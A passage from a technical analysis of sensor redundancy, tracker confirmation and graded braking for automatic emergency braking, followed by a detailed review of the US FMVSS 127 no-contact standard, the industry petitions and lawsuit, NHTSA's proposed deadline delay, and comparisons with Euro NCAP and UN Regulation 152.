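| One channel alone | 1% | 0.1% |
| Either of two | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Both of two | 1.99% | 0.0001% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.0003% |

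*Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) applies the "both" rule. The radar proposes a target, and the camera checks a small patch of the image around it. The check takes 0.12 milliseconds on average, so it adds almost no delay. But the camera never checks for a pedestrian the radar doesn't report. The system also brakes only for targets 3 to 25 metres away, while the car in the earlier RSS example needs 26 metres to stop from 50 km/h.

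*GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) adds a separate camera-based brake to a learned driving system, following the "either" rule. In simulation, a first version triggered at least one second before impact in 38 of 41 front collisions, but it also triggered in 29 of 46 drives without any incident. Most of these false alarms came from cars parked at the kerb, whose boxes in the image extended into the planned path. The cars were real, so removing phantom detections would not have prevented these alarms. The simulated car did not react to the braking, so the test does not show how many of the 38 collisions it would have prevented.

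A better-shaped critical zone can help with parked cars. In *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Pan, Nenchev and colleagues (2026) give a second channel its own lidar and control of the brakes, but let it react only to objects in the strip of road that the car's body will sweep. They simulated approaches at up to 30 km/h to a cylinder on the outer edge of that strip. With a simpler four-sided zone, the channel always detected the cylinder, but in 36 percent of trials it did so too late to prevent a collision. With the swept strip, it detected the cylinder in time in every trial. The experiment did not measure false alarms, because every trial was on course for a collision.

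### Misses that two sensors share

The multiplication $m_1 m_2$ works only if the channels miss different objects. If both have the same miss rate $m$ and their misses have a correlation of $\rho$, the share of objects that both miss is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + \rho\, m(1-m)$$

For a miss rate of 1 percent, this gives:

| Correlation | Missed by both channels |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 0.01 | 0.02% |
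| 0.1 | 0.11% |
| 0.6 | 0.60% |

A correlation of just 0.01 doubles the misses, and at 0.6 the second channel removes only 40 percent of them.

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* measured correlations of 0.57 to 0.74 between the errors of paired neural networks that classified handwritten letters or small photographs. Training the two networks on separate data lowered the correlation from 0.71 to about 0.58 for letters, while giving them different designs made almost no difference. Both networks in a pair received the same images, so the result applies better to two detectors sharing a camera than to a camera and a lidar.

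Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, provide figures for different sensors. They ran a camera detector and a lidar detector on 187,544 labelled nuScenes objects and recorded which of the two found each one. The last column below multiplies the two miss rates:

| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both miss, if independent |
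|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% |

Within 10 metres, acting on a detection from either detector would cut misses to a third of the lidar's rate. That is still almost twice the rate expected if the two detectors missed objects independently. The correlation between their misses at this range is about 0.16, much lower than between networks that share images but far too high to estimate the combined miss rate by multiplying the individual rates.

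The miss rates are a poor guide to how often a car misses critical objects, because the labels include partly hidden objects and a reported box counted as a miss if it overlapped the real one too little.

Some objects are hard for every sensor to detect. Cao and colleagues found that both detectors missed 82 percent of distant pedestrians who returned few lidar points. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) reports that partial occlusion strongly affected all six pedestrian detectors it examined, especially the three that used cameras. Adding a second sensor in almost the same position on the car does little to help detect a child behind a parked van.

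A second sensor helps most when something impairs only the first. In an example from *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025), a system using a partly blocked lidar missed every object in the frame, but detected them when a clear camera was added. With the blocked lidar alone, it did not detect one of the missed objects until five frames later, when the object was closer.

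Glare is similar because it blinds a camera but has little effect on the lidar's own laser light. Fog is worse because it degrades both. In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) sort sensor faults into hardware, environmental, calibration and software faults, and combinations of these. For example, a timing error between sensors can spoil their combined output even if each works properly. Possenti and colleagues note that public datasets of difficult conditions mostly cover weather, so a correlation measured on them probably leaves out many shared faults. Their software can add 94 kinds of fault to camera, lidar and radar recordings, which would let an evaluator test what happens when several sensors fail together.

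Even a separate brake channel may share a weakness with the main system. Pan and colleagues' channel gets the planned path from the main driving software, so it would monitor the wrong strip of road if the car left that path. A full-detection test should therefore count the objects that the combined system misses, rather than multiply the channels' separate miss rates.

### Confirmation over several frames

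A tracker can reduce both misses and false alarms without a second sensor by applying the same $k$-out-of-$n$ formula to frames. Suppose a detector finds a pedestrian in 90 percent of frames and mistakes a certain shadow for an object in 1 percent. If the tracker requires detections in three of five frames, and errors are independent, it misses the pedestrian 0.9 percent of the time and accepts the shadow 0.001 percent of the time.

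Filtering over time also reduces false alarms in practice, although the available measurement isn't for object detection. *LSRE* (2025), a system that warns of risky driving situations, gave false alarms in 8.29 percent of frames during 30 minutes of normal simulated driving. A filter over successive frames cut this to 0.98 percent. The test contained no dangerous events, so it couldn't measure whether the filter delayed or suppressed real warnings.

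The price of confirmation is distance. *Provident Vehicle Detection at Night for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2021) describes a system that checks a detected vehicle over five frames at 30 frames a second, which takes about 167 milliseconds. The table compares this with waiting for later frames at ten frames a second:

| Confirmation | Wait | Distance at 50 km/h | Distance at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
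| Second frame, 10 per second | 0.1 s | 1.4 m | 2.8 m |
| Five frames, 30 per second | 0.167 s | 2.3 m | 4.6 m |
| Third frame, 10 per second | 0.2 s | 2.8 m | 5.6 m |
| Fifth frame, 10 per second | 0.4 s | 5.6 m | 11.1 m |

These distances matter when the car has no room to spare. Suppose it is travelling at 50 km/h and could just stop in time by braking immediately at 6 m/s². If braking starts 0.2 seconds later, the car hits the obstacle at about 21 km/h.

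A study of US pedestrian crashes by Haus, Sherony and Gabler, described in *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (2021), is consistent with this calculation. In their model, automatic braking prevented more collisions when its delay was shorter.

A system can skip confirmation when there is no time to wait for it. The brake channel from Pan and colleagues normally brakes only after an object appears in two or three successive lidar scans, but it brakes at once for a newly detected object that is very close and blocks enough of the path. This exception brings back some of the false alarms that confirmation removes, but only for objects near the car.

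Confirmation can also make a short gap in detection more dangerous. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) describes motorway simulations in which the car ahead disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds and the controller treated it as a new object when it reappeared. Braking started 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27 percent of the runs ended in a collision. A tracker that keeps an object's history through short gaps would not need to confirm the object again.

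Tracker confirmation works best against brief, random errors. It doesn't filter out false detections that persist, and as *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) points out, a tracker cannot repair a detector's misses. A pass/fail test should count an object as detected only when the tracker confirms it, because the car won't brake hard before then.

### Easing off before braking hard

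A car that may have detected an object can ease off instead of driving on or braking as hard as it can. Easing off needlessly does much less harm than braking hard needlessly, so the car can ease off at a much lower probability that the object is real.

Suppose a car at 50 km/h detects a doubtful object and takes one second to check it. If it holds its speed during the check and then brakes at 6 m/s², it travels 30 metres before stopping. If it slows at 2 m/s² during the check and then brakes just as hard, it travels about 25. With a real obstacle 27 metres ahead, the first car hits it at about 21 km/h and the second stops in time. If the object turns out to be a phantom, the second car has lost about 7 km/h. Uber's system in the Tempe crash was instead designed to suppress braking during its one-second delay.

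*Tackling Existence Probabilities of Objects with Motion Planning for Automated Urban Driving* (2020) describes a planner that accounts for the probability that a detected vehicle is real. While an uncertain vehicle is far enough away, the planner blends the path it would take if the vehicle were real with the path it would take if there were no vehicle, weighting each by its probability, so the car slows smoothly. The planner's basic safety conditions apply however unlikely the vehicle is to be real. *Decision-theoretic MPC* (2023) similarly lets a car delay its decision only while it could still avoid a collision by braking fully.

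A car can start responding before its detector reports anything. *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) simulated a car passing places where a pedestrian might be hidden. When the car's starting probability that someone was there was zero, it kept its speed and hit the pedestrian. The higher the starting probability, the earlier and more strongly it slowed. This approach covers hidden people, whom most detection gates exclude, but it also slows the car at places where nobody is hidden.

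Graded responses work well with two sensors. The car could slow gently when either channel reports an object and brake hard only when both do. With independent errors and the rates in the first table, it would respond to 99.99 percent of objects, and phantoms would trigger hard braking in only one image in a million. But it would only slow gently for about 2 percent of real objects until the second channel detected them, so it also needs a rule for braking hard on a single channel's report when little time is left to stop.

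The main drawback of gentle braking is a slower and less comfortable ride, especially when phantoms last. A car braking at 2 m/s² from 50 km/h stops in seven seconds, and one phantom that Kaul and colleagues found lasted 19 seconds. Gentle braking also does little to protect a pedestrian who steps out just ahead, and nothing to protect an object that no channel reports. For instance, the emergency-braking model in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) can brake lightly or fully, but does neither if it hasn't detected the obstacle.

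### A geometric check beside the learned detector

Nobody can yet work out in advance every object that a large learned detector will miss. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that this is possible for Depth Clustering, an older lidar method that uses only geometry. The analysis covers the method's main step, which separates the road from obstacles.

A lidar sends out beams at different downward angles. Starting with the lowest beam, the method calculates the slope from each measured point to the next. On a flat road the slope is close to zero. If the slope changes by more than a threshold $\alpha_{th}$, here 10 degrees, the method treats the point as part of an obstacle.

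Let $H_L$ be the height of the lidar and $\xi_r$ the downward angle of beam $r$. At distance $D$, the beam's height above the road is

$$H_r(D) = H_L - D\tan\xi_r$$

Let $r$ be the lowest beam that is still above the road at that distance. The method detects an upright obstacle of height $h$ on a flat road if and only if one of two conditions holds:

$$h \geq H_{r+1}(D)$$

$$\text{or}\quad H_r(D) \leq h < H_{r+1}(D) \;\text{ and }\; \arctan\frac{H_r(D)}{D - H_L/\tan\xi_{r-1}} > \alpha_{th}$$

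In the first case at least two beams hit the obstacle, and the slope between the points they hit is vertical. In the second case only one beam hits it, so the slope up from the last point on the road has to be steep enough by itself.

For example, a lidar might sit 2.2 metres above the road with beams pointing 3.0, 2.7 and 2.4 degrees down, and an obstacle 45 metres away. The first beam hits the road 3 metres in front of the obstacle. The other two reach the obstacle's position at heights of 8 and 31 centimetres. The method is certain to detect a box 35 centimetres high, because both beams hit it. It misses a box 20 centimetres high, because only one beam hits it and the slope from the first beam's point on the road to that hit is just 1.5 degrees.

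The guarantee depends on three conditions:

- Every beam must return a measurable signal from the first solid surface it hits. Fog, rain, dust and smoke can prevent this, as can very reflective, dark or transparent surfaces.
- The obstacle must be wide enough for the beams not to pass on either side of it. At 75 metres this takes less than 20 centimetres with the lidar in the Waymo Open Dataset.
- At least one beam must hit the road in front of the obstacle. With the same lidar, this excludes anything closer than 6.7 metres.

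Bansal and colleagues also extend the result to sloping roads, leaning or raised obstacles, and small measurement errors.

They then tested the method on 16 clear-weather Waymo scenes. After removing objects that were too close and those that could not collide with the car, they had 7,565 left. Automatic scoring counted 7,402 hits and 163 possible misses. The researchers inspected the possible misses manually and concluded that none were real. They attributed 153 to badly placed labels and the other ten to a vehicle that the method had detected as two objects.

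This is full recall on a stated set, but it is limited evidence about driving in general. The count of 7,565 is per frame, so it can include the same vehicle many times. Treating each of the 16 scenes as one independent trial gives a 95 percent upper bound of 17 percent on the share of scenes with a miss. The researchers also checked only the possible misses by hand, not the hits. They removed objects that were too close, including some that a car most needs to detect. A low-mounted lidar, like the one Pan and colleagues use, could cover the area close to the car.

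*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) turns the method into a safety layer for a self-driving car. The car normally relies on its learned detectors. If the geometric check finds an obstacle the detectors haven't reported, and the car could collide with it before stopping, the safety layer brakes. This is an "either" rule limited to a critical zone.

For stationary obstacles above a chosen height, the design guarantees that braking prevents a collision as long as the car stays below

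$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{(aL)^2 + 2aD_{\text{stop}}} - aL$$

where $a$ is the braking rate, $L$ the delay before braking and $D_{\text{stop}}$ the distance at which detection is certain, minus a safety margin. With braking at 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 seconds, the limit in their simulator was 17.71 metres per second, or 64 km/h. That implies a stopping distance of about 21 metres, although the lidar's range was 100. The delay is also optimistic, because the software alone took up to 0.048 seconds. With a total delay of half a second, the limit falls to about 52 km/h.

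In simulation, the researchers deleted obstacles from the learned detectors' output. Below the speed limit, the car did as well as one that braked from the start, but above it, more runs ended in collisions.

The geometric check takes 7 milliseconds on average, compared with 69 for the learned lidar software. Its false alarms are less well understood, and the analysis doesn't cover the steps of Depth Clustering that reduce false detections. In the one example without deleted obstacles, the safety layer caused some extra braking with little effect on speed, but the car had started at only 1 metre per second.

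*MirrorGuard* (2026) shows that a geometric method can react to phantom objects that learned detectors mostly ignore. In 216 lidar scans where a mirror created a phantom object, one learned detector labelled it as a car in 13 scans and another did so in 4. Simply grouping nearby lidar points, however, turned such reflections into obstacles, and the driving software Autoware stops for any obstacle in its path.

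Even a perfect geometric check would not prevent collisions with other causes. The guarantee doesn't cover an object moving towards the car's path, and the safety layer doesn't intervene when the learned detectors report an object but the car responds badly. The safety layer would probably not have braked in Tempe, then, because Uber's software reported an object but mispredicted its path.

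## Pass/fail braking tests in law: the US no-contact rule and other regimes

FMVSS 127, the US standard for automatic emergency braking (AEB), is the closest legal counterpart to a pass/fail test of full detection. A car fails if it touches the vehicle or pedestrian dummy ahead of it in any test run. But the standard tests a whole car with driver assistance rather than a detector alone, so a car with an excellent detector could fail because of weak brakes, and one that stopped detecting the dummy for a few frames could still pass if it braked in time.

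Congress ordered an AEB rule in 2021, and NHTSA adopted this one in May 2024. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) estimates that the rule will save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries a year, at an annual cost of about $354 million. Most of the cost is for software, because NHTSA expects only 5 percent of vehicles to need an extra radar.

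The standard requires much more than carmakers had promised. In 2016, 20 of them pledged to fit AEB to nearly all their vehicles. *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, reports that they have now done so. Under the pledge, a system has to slow the car by 10 mph in a test at either 12 or 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both, so a car can satisfy it in the 25 mph test and still hit the target at 15 mph.

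### What the car must not touch

The standard applies to cars, vans, pickups and other vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds (4,536 kg). Its current text, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, sets these tests:

| What is ahead | Speed of the tested car | Light |
|---|---|---|
| A stopped car | 10–80 km/h, or 70–100 km/h with some driver braking | Day |
| A car moving at 20 km/h | 40–80 km/h, or 70–100 km/h with some driver braking | Day |
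| A car 12–40 m ahead that brakes at 0.3–0.5 g | 50 or 80 km/h, with and without driver braking | Day |
| An adult crossing from the right at 5 km/h | 10–60 km/h | Day and dark |
| An adult crossing from the left at 8 km/h | 10–60 km/h | Day |
| A child crossing from behind parked cars at 5 km/h | 10–50 km/h | Day |
| An adult standing in the lane | 10–55 km/h | Day and dark |
| An adult walking ahead in the same direction at 5 km/h | 10–65 km/h | Day and dark |

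A robot presses the brake pedal in place of a driver about one second after the car's collision warning. It presses hard enough to slow the car at 0.4 g (one g is 9.8 m/s²), and the AEB system has to supply the rest of the braking.

Testers may pick any speed and, in tests where the car ahead brakes, any gap and braking rate within set ranges, so a carmaker has to be confident that its car will pass at every combination. Passing a set of runs is direct evidence only about the speeds tested.

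Testers run the pedestrian tests in the dark at no more than 0.2 lux, about the light of a full moon, once with low beams and once with high beams. These tests matter because 77 percent of US pedestrian deaths happen in the dark. The tests with a car ahead all take place in daylight, although NHTSA found that 43 percent of fatal rear-end crashes by light vehicles in 2019 happened in the dark.

The track is dry and straight, the sensors are clean, and no rain or fog is allowed. The only targets are a passenger car and pedestrian dummies, so a system could pass without ever detecting a cyclist, a motorcycle or a truck. IIHS has used a motorcycle and a semitrailer as targets in its own ratings since 2024.

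The standard also requires AEB to operate at up to 145 km/h when a collision with a vehicle is imminent, and up to 73 km/h for a pedestrian. No track test covers the top of either range, and the standard doesn't specify how well AEB must work at those speeds. Carmakers asked NHTSA to define "operate", but it declined.

### How early the car has to brake

In its petition against the standard, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the main trade group for carmakers in the United States, modelled a car that brakes at up to 0.9 g and builds up to that rate at 3 g per second. A car that has to stop completely must start braking this long before it would otherwise hit the target:

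$$t = \frac{v}{2a} + \frac{a}{2j}$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $a$ its full braking rate and $j$ the rate at which braking builds up. At 80 km/h with a stopped car ahead, the result is 1.4 seconds, or 31 metres. At 60 km/h it is 1.1 seconds.

In 1.1 seconds, a dummy walking at 5 km/h covers 1.5 metres. If it is heading for the middle of a car 1.8 metres wide, it is still about 60 centimetres outside the car's path when braking has to begin. The dummy that crosses from the left at 8 km/h is well over a metre outside the path. To pass at these speeds, a car has to predict that people not yet in its way will keep walking, and brake for them. Real pedestrians sometimes stop at the kerb, in which case the car will have braked unnecessarily even though its detector made no mistake.

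### Two tests for needless braking

FMVSS 127 also has two pass/fail tests for false activation. In one, the car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate of the kind used to cover holes in the road during construction. In the other, it drives at the same speed between two parked cars 4.5 metres apart. The car fails if AEB adds 0.25 g or more to the driver's own braking.

This limit is fairly generous. A car can brake at just under 0.25 g for a steel plate, losing almost 9 km/h every second, and still pass. The mildest slowdowns that Tesla drivers typically reported, 10 mph over three seconds, could stay within the limit.

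Two scenes will also reveal few of the objects and structures that trigger AEB by mistake. Both tests take place in daylight on an empty track, and the standard rules out any test under a bridge or sign gantry. Federal Register (2024) records a comment from the suppliers' association MEMA that drivers of many existing vehicles can switch AEB off where particular objects or structures predictably cause false activations.

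NHTSA acknowledges that the two tests are not comprehensive. It chose them because it considers them the most common situations of this kind and because both are known to cause problems for existing systems. They help exclude a crude design that brakes for any large piece of metal, but they cannot show how often a system would brake needlessly on the road, which depends on thousands of different scenes.

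### Should a light touch count as a failure?

The Alliance, Toyota, Volkswagen and the small sports-car maker Glickenhaus petitioned NHTSA to change the standard. In November 2024, NHTSA (2024) corrected one test and clarified some wording but rejected the requests that would have loosened the no-contact rule.

Toyota and Volkswagen had asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h, partly to reduce false alarms. They argued that NHTSA already accepts impacts at that speed, because AEB doesn't have to work below 10 km/h. NHTSA answered that switching on at a low speed and finishing a stop are different tasks. None of the systems it tested worked below 5 km/h, and some good ones did not work below 10. But a system already braking from a higher speed can continue until the car stops. This seems right, and it refutes the claim that the rule is inconsistent.

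NHTSA also estimated that allowing cars to touch pedestrians at low speed would cause one more death, 3 more serious injuries, 31 more moderate ones and 2,192 more minor ones each year. It values this harm at $179.1 million, or 4.9 percent of the benefit it expects from pedestrian braking. A pedestrian struck at 5 mph or less has a 75 percent chance of a minor injury and a 1 percent chance of a serious or worse one. NHTSA says its data are too limited to give a precise figure for impacts between cars.

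Whether the harm is worth accepting depends on what carmakers would gain in return. Under full braking at 0.9 g, a car needs very little road to lose its last 10 km/h (2.8 metres per second):

$$\frac{2.8^2}{2 \times 8.8} \approx 0.44 \text{ m}$$

A car travelling at 60 km/h covers 44 centimetres in less than 0.03 seconds, so allowing contact at 10 km/h would let the system brake only that much later. The delay is shorter than one frame at ten or even thirty frames a second, so it can hardly make much difference to false alarms.

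The allowance would help a car that almost stops in time. In NHTSA's 2023 tests, the best car avoided contact in every situation except one, in which the car ahead braked. It touched that car in three of five runs, at about 5 km/h or less. Under the carmakers' proposal, it would have passed in every situation. The proposal therefore makes more sense as a tolerance for small variations in braking than as a way to prevent needless stops.

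### How many runs a car gets

Carmakers also asked for repeated runs. They suggested that a car should pass if it avoids contact in 5 of 7 runs or 3 of 5, or if it fails the first run and succeeds in the next three. The Alliance listed many test conditions that vary, such as road surface, temperature, dust, headlamp aim and wear on the dummy. By its figures, a change in weather alone can alter the stopping distance by 2.5 to 3 metres on the same track.

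NHTSA replied that FMVSS 135, the federal standard for ordinary brakes, allows several attempts because a human test driver presses the pedal and typically needs three or four stops to achieve the car's best braking performance. In FMVSS 127 tests, the AEB system or a robot applies the brakes. NHTSA added that many items on the Alliance's list, such as the track and the aim of the headlamps, stay the same from one run to the next, so repeating the run would not cancel out their effects.

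The second point is sound. The first explains why the older standard is no precedent, but it doesn't show that a single run is enough. Replacing the driver with a robot removes variation in how the pedal is pressed, but the perception system can still vary between runs. In NHTSA's own results, one car avoided contact in two of five runs of the same test.

A carmaker can deal with most of this variation by designing in a margin, for example by making the car stop 3 metres short in good conditions. The Alliance says manufacturers build in such margins for the brake standard. However, a larger margin requires the car to brake earlier. At 80 km/h, an extra 3 metres means the car has to predict what other road users will do 0.14 seconds further ahead.

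NHTSA could have argued more simply that the 5-of-7 rule passes a car that hits the dummy twice. Good systems are more likely to pass under this rule than in a single run, and poor ones are less likely to, but a standard that permits two collisions with a child dummy would be hard to explain to the public.

The standard doesn't limit the number of runs either. The Alliance objected that NHTSA could keep testing a car until it failed once, or wear out its tyres by driving it thousands of miles first. NHTSA replied that any cap would be arbitrary. It said the standard tests cars in new condition, and that the agency would not count a failure caused by wear.

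This deals with worn tyres but not with chance failures. A car that avoids contact 999 times in 1,000 will hit the dummy if testers continue for long enough. Taken literally, a ban on contact in any run requires a failure rate of zero, which no car can reach and no finite test can demonstrate. In practice, how strict the standard is depends on how many runs NHTSA chooses to do. It would be fairer to fix that number in advance, as an evaluator should for any pass/fail test of full detection.

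### Can cars pass at all?

US law requires a safety standard to be practicable but lets NHTSA set standards that force carmakers to improve their technology. NHTSA based its case for practicability largely on the best performers. The car that came closest to passing cost less than the average new car, and its maker had not designed it for the standard. NHTSA also cited IIHS tests in which vehicles approached a stationary car at 70 km/h. The share of vehicles that avoided contact in every run rose from 10 percent in the 2023 model year to 56 percent in 2024.

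The Alliance used NHTSA's test results to argue the opposite. At 64 km/h and above, fewer than half of the tested cars avoided the vehicle ahead in every run. With pedestrian dummies, cars failed more than a quarter of the runs even at 16 km/h, and no car passed every run at 65 km/h in the dark.

Both descriptions can be accurate. One car that nearly passed is good evidence that the required braking is technically possible, but weaker evidence that every model can achieve it in every run by 2029. It is no evidence about false alarms, because a car that always stops for the dummy may be braking at the slightest sign of an obstacle.

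One of the Alliance's complaints led NHTSA to change the test with a child behind parked cars. The Alliance calculated that a narrow car would normally have about 0.35 seconds to detect the child and start braking, but only 0.15 seconds if every measurement fell at the unfavourable end of its tolerance. NHTSA confirmed the problem and moved the parked cars slightly farther from the test car's path.

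Even 0.35 seconds is enough for only three frames at ten frames a second. A tracker that waits for the third frame before confirming an object uses 0.2 seconds of that time. The test therefore discourages this wait, which is one of the main defences against phantom detections.

### The argument over false alarms

Carmakers warned that systems tuned to pass would brake needlessly more often, causing rear-end collisions. Toyota argued that at high speed AEB has to act too early to determine what the driver ahead intends. Volkswagen made the same argument about pedestrians, who may stop or step back on their own. The Alliance added that a car that reacts within 0.35 seconds brakes faster than the human driver behind it can. The risk of being hit from behind also exists when a car brakes for a real child, so the Alliance's argument applies to hard braking in general as much as to false alarms.

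NHTSA called the warnings speculative. None of the petitioners had provided data showing that false positives would increase, or by how much, and NHTSA knew of no such data elsewhere. It said well-designed systems can avoid false positives, for instance by using redundant sensors and updating their information as the car approaches.

However, NHTSA had no measurement either. In its cost-benefit analysis, it assumed that cars built to the standard would have the same rate of false positives as cars already on the road, and it acknowledged that dropping this assumption would reduce the estimated benefits. NHTSA therefore assumed an answer to the question the carmakers had raised, and the previous sections give some reason to doubt that answer. With the same detector, reducing misses increases phantom detections. The rate would stay the same only if carmakers also improved their sensors and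 software, which NHTSA expects them to do.

Its fallback argument is stronger. The estimated benefits are 17 to 21 times the costs, leaving a net gain of at least $5.8 billion over the vehicles' lifetimes. Additional false alarms would have to do as much harm as about 500 deaths to cancel that gain, using the US transport department's value of $11.6 million per life. Nothing in the complaints about Tesla and Honda cars suggests harm on that scale, but those complaints are a poor measure, and most of today's systems brake later than the standard would require.

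Both carmakers and NHTSA are open to criticism. Carmakers can record how often their own cars brake and were better placed than anyone to supply the missing figures. NHTSA set an exact limit for one kind of error without knowing how often the other occurs.

### Recalls as the remedy

NHTSA relies on its power to order recalls for safety defects to address needless braking outside the two track tests. It argues that false alarms arise in too many ways for a fixed test to cover, and that an investigation can weigh the facts of each case. Carmakers have already recalled vehicles for needless braking.

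The Alliance considers this unfair because the standard would push carmakers towards more sensitive systems. It compared false alarms to the injuries from early airbags, which inflated with a fixed, high force. NHTSA dealt with those injuries by changing the standard and did not treat the older cars as defective. NHTSA rejects the comparison because the force was inherent in meeting the airbag rule, whereas no rule requires a car to brake for an obstacle that isn't there. It instead compares false alarms to airbag inflators that burst, which were faulty designs.

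NHTSA is right that the standard doesn't require phantom braking, but regulation treats needless braking very differently from failure to avoid contact. A carmaker knows exactly what counts as a failure to avoid contact, and has to satisfy the rule before selling the car. It has no target rate for needless braking, and will learn whether its rate was acceptable only after customers have complained, possibly years later. NHTSA, for example, opened its Tesla investigation in 2022 and closed it in 2026. A developer who has to trade one error against the other will naturally prioritise avoiding contact, because that requirement has a definite pass mark.

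FMVSS 127 also bans any switch whose only purpose is to turn AEB off, except in police vehicles, and requires AEB to come back on each time the car starts, except in some off-road modes. Honda and the car dealers' association told NHTSA that the ban could lead to substantially more false positives. The dealers also cited a Consumer Reports survey in which only 59 percent of respondents were satisfied with their AEB. NHTSA replied in the Federal Register that an off switch does not solve an engineering problem.

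The ban protects pedestrians from drivers who would switch the system off after a few false alarms. It also makes a low false-alarm rate more important, because an owner whose car brakes at the same bridge every morning can do little to stop it.

### The lawsuit and the proposed delay

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025) challenged the standard in the federal appeals court in Washington on 17 January 2025. Consumer Reports called the lawsuit "profoundly disappointing" in *Auto industry group sues to stop lifesaving automatic emergency braking rule*.

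Three days after the filing, the incoming Trump administration froze new regulations. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Delays Light Vehicle AEB Final Rule* (2025) reports that NHTSA then postponed the November 2024 amendments to 20 March 2025. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that the government asked the court in February 2025 to pause the case while it reviewed the standard, and that the carmakers did not object. The case was still on hold in April 2026, so no court has yet ruled on the no-contact requirement.

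On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed to move the main deadline from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031. Small manufacturers, and companies that finish or modify vehicles, would have until September 2032. The 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA issues a final rule.

NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* justifies the extension with preliminary tests of 2025 models, which found that current systems have trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said that "the technology has not progressed as much as expected."

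Two years earlier, the same agency had cited rapid progress as a reason to keep the 2029 deadline. The findings are compatible, since the IIHS tests it cited then had cars approach a stationary car at 70 km/h, while the standard goes up to 100 km/h and includes pedestrians in the dark. High speed and darkness were already the weakest part of the evidence in 2024. The new results make the Alliance's doubts about 2029 look better founded, but they don't show that the standard can't be met.

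In its announcement, NHTSA also mentions clearer tolerances for test speeds and a procedure to check that a car detects faults in its own AEB, but it does not mention allowing contact or repeated runs. An earlier plan went further, easing the performance tests as well as extending the deadline, according to the law firm Sidley. The no-contact rule could still change, because NHTSA has asked for public comments on whether the standard is practicable.

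It has also asked for data that both sides lacked in 2024, on needless braking and the risk from unexpected stops. To help settle the dispute, the answers would have to give the number of all needless stops per kilometre driven, including harmless ones, instead of another count of complaints. They would also have to compare today's systems with versions tuned to pass the tests. Carmakers could make this comparison by running the tuned software in cars on the road, without letting it control the brakes, and recording when it would have braked.

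In its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026), Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of safety organisations and insurers, calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous. The group notes that carmakers already had more than five years to comply and that 90 percent of new cars have some form of AEB. It also finds the delay hard to reconcile with the government's efforts to deploy driverless cars faster, since those cars also have to brake for obstacles.

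The 90 percent figure is weak support for the 2029 deadline. It counts systems that meet the voluntary pledge, and slowing by 10 mph in a low-speed test is much easier than stopping for a pedestrian in the dark at 60 km/h. The comparison with driverless cars is more useful as a point about policy than about technology. Driverless cars typically carry more sensors than an ordinary new car, so their ability to stop is little evidence of what a cheap camera and radar can do by 2029.

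### Tests elsewhere

Other regimes mostly avoid an absolute rule on contact. The US New Car Assessment Program, in which NHTSA rates new cars for buyers, uses a rule similar to the 5-of-7 rule that carmakers wanted. A poor rating cannot keep a car off the market. NHTSA planned to add pedestrian braking for the 2026 model year but postponed this by one year (NHTSA, 2025).

Euro NCAP also rates cars rather than approving them. A car that collides in one of its braking tests loses points, but other results in the same stage can offset the loss. Euro NCAP's tests otherwise resemble the American ones. NHTSA says it chose the same range of gaps to the braking car ahead as Euro NCAP, and that its lowest speed, 10 km/h, matches Euro NCAP's.

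UN Regulation No. 152, the AEB rule in Europe and many other countries, is a legal requirement like FMVSS 127, but a car can fail some test runs and still pass. Testers run each scenario twice and may add a third run if one of the two fails. The car must succeed in two runs of each scenario, and it may fail no more than 10 percent of all runs against cars and no more than 10 percent of those against pedestrians. At higher speeds, the rule also permits contact if the car has slowed enough. It covers false reactions less through track tests than through a design assessment, in which the manufacturer has to show that the system avoids braking when no collision is imminent.

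The UN rule lets drivers turn AEB off, as long as this takes at least two deliberate actions and the system comes back on when the car next starts. Volkswagen gave NHTSA data from more than 30,000 such cars in Europe. Drivers switched AEB off more than ten times in only 0.2 percent of the cars, and on fewer than 0.005 percent of over 12 million trips. This suggests that needless braking rarely annoys European drivers enough to make them switch AEB off. NHTSA dismissed the data because roads and driving habits differ between Europe and the United States. A better reason for caution is that these cars only had to meet the more lenient UN tests, so their drivers' behavior is a poor guide to how people would react to a system tuned for FMVSS 127.

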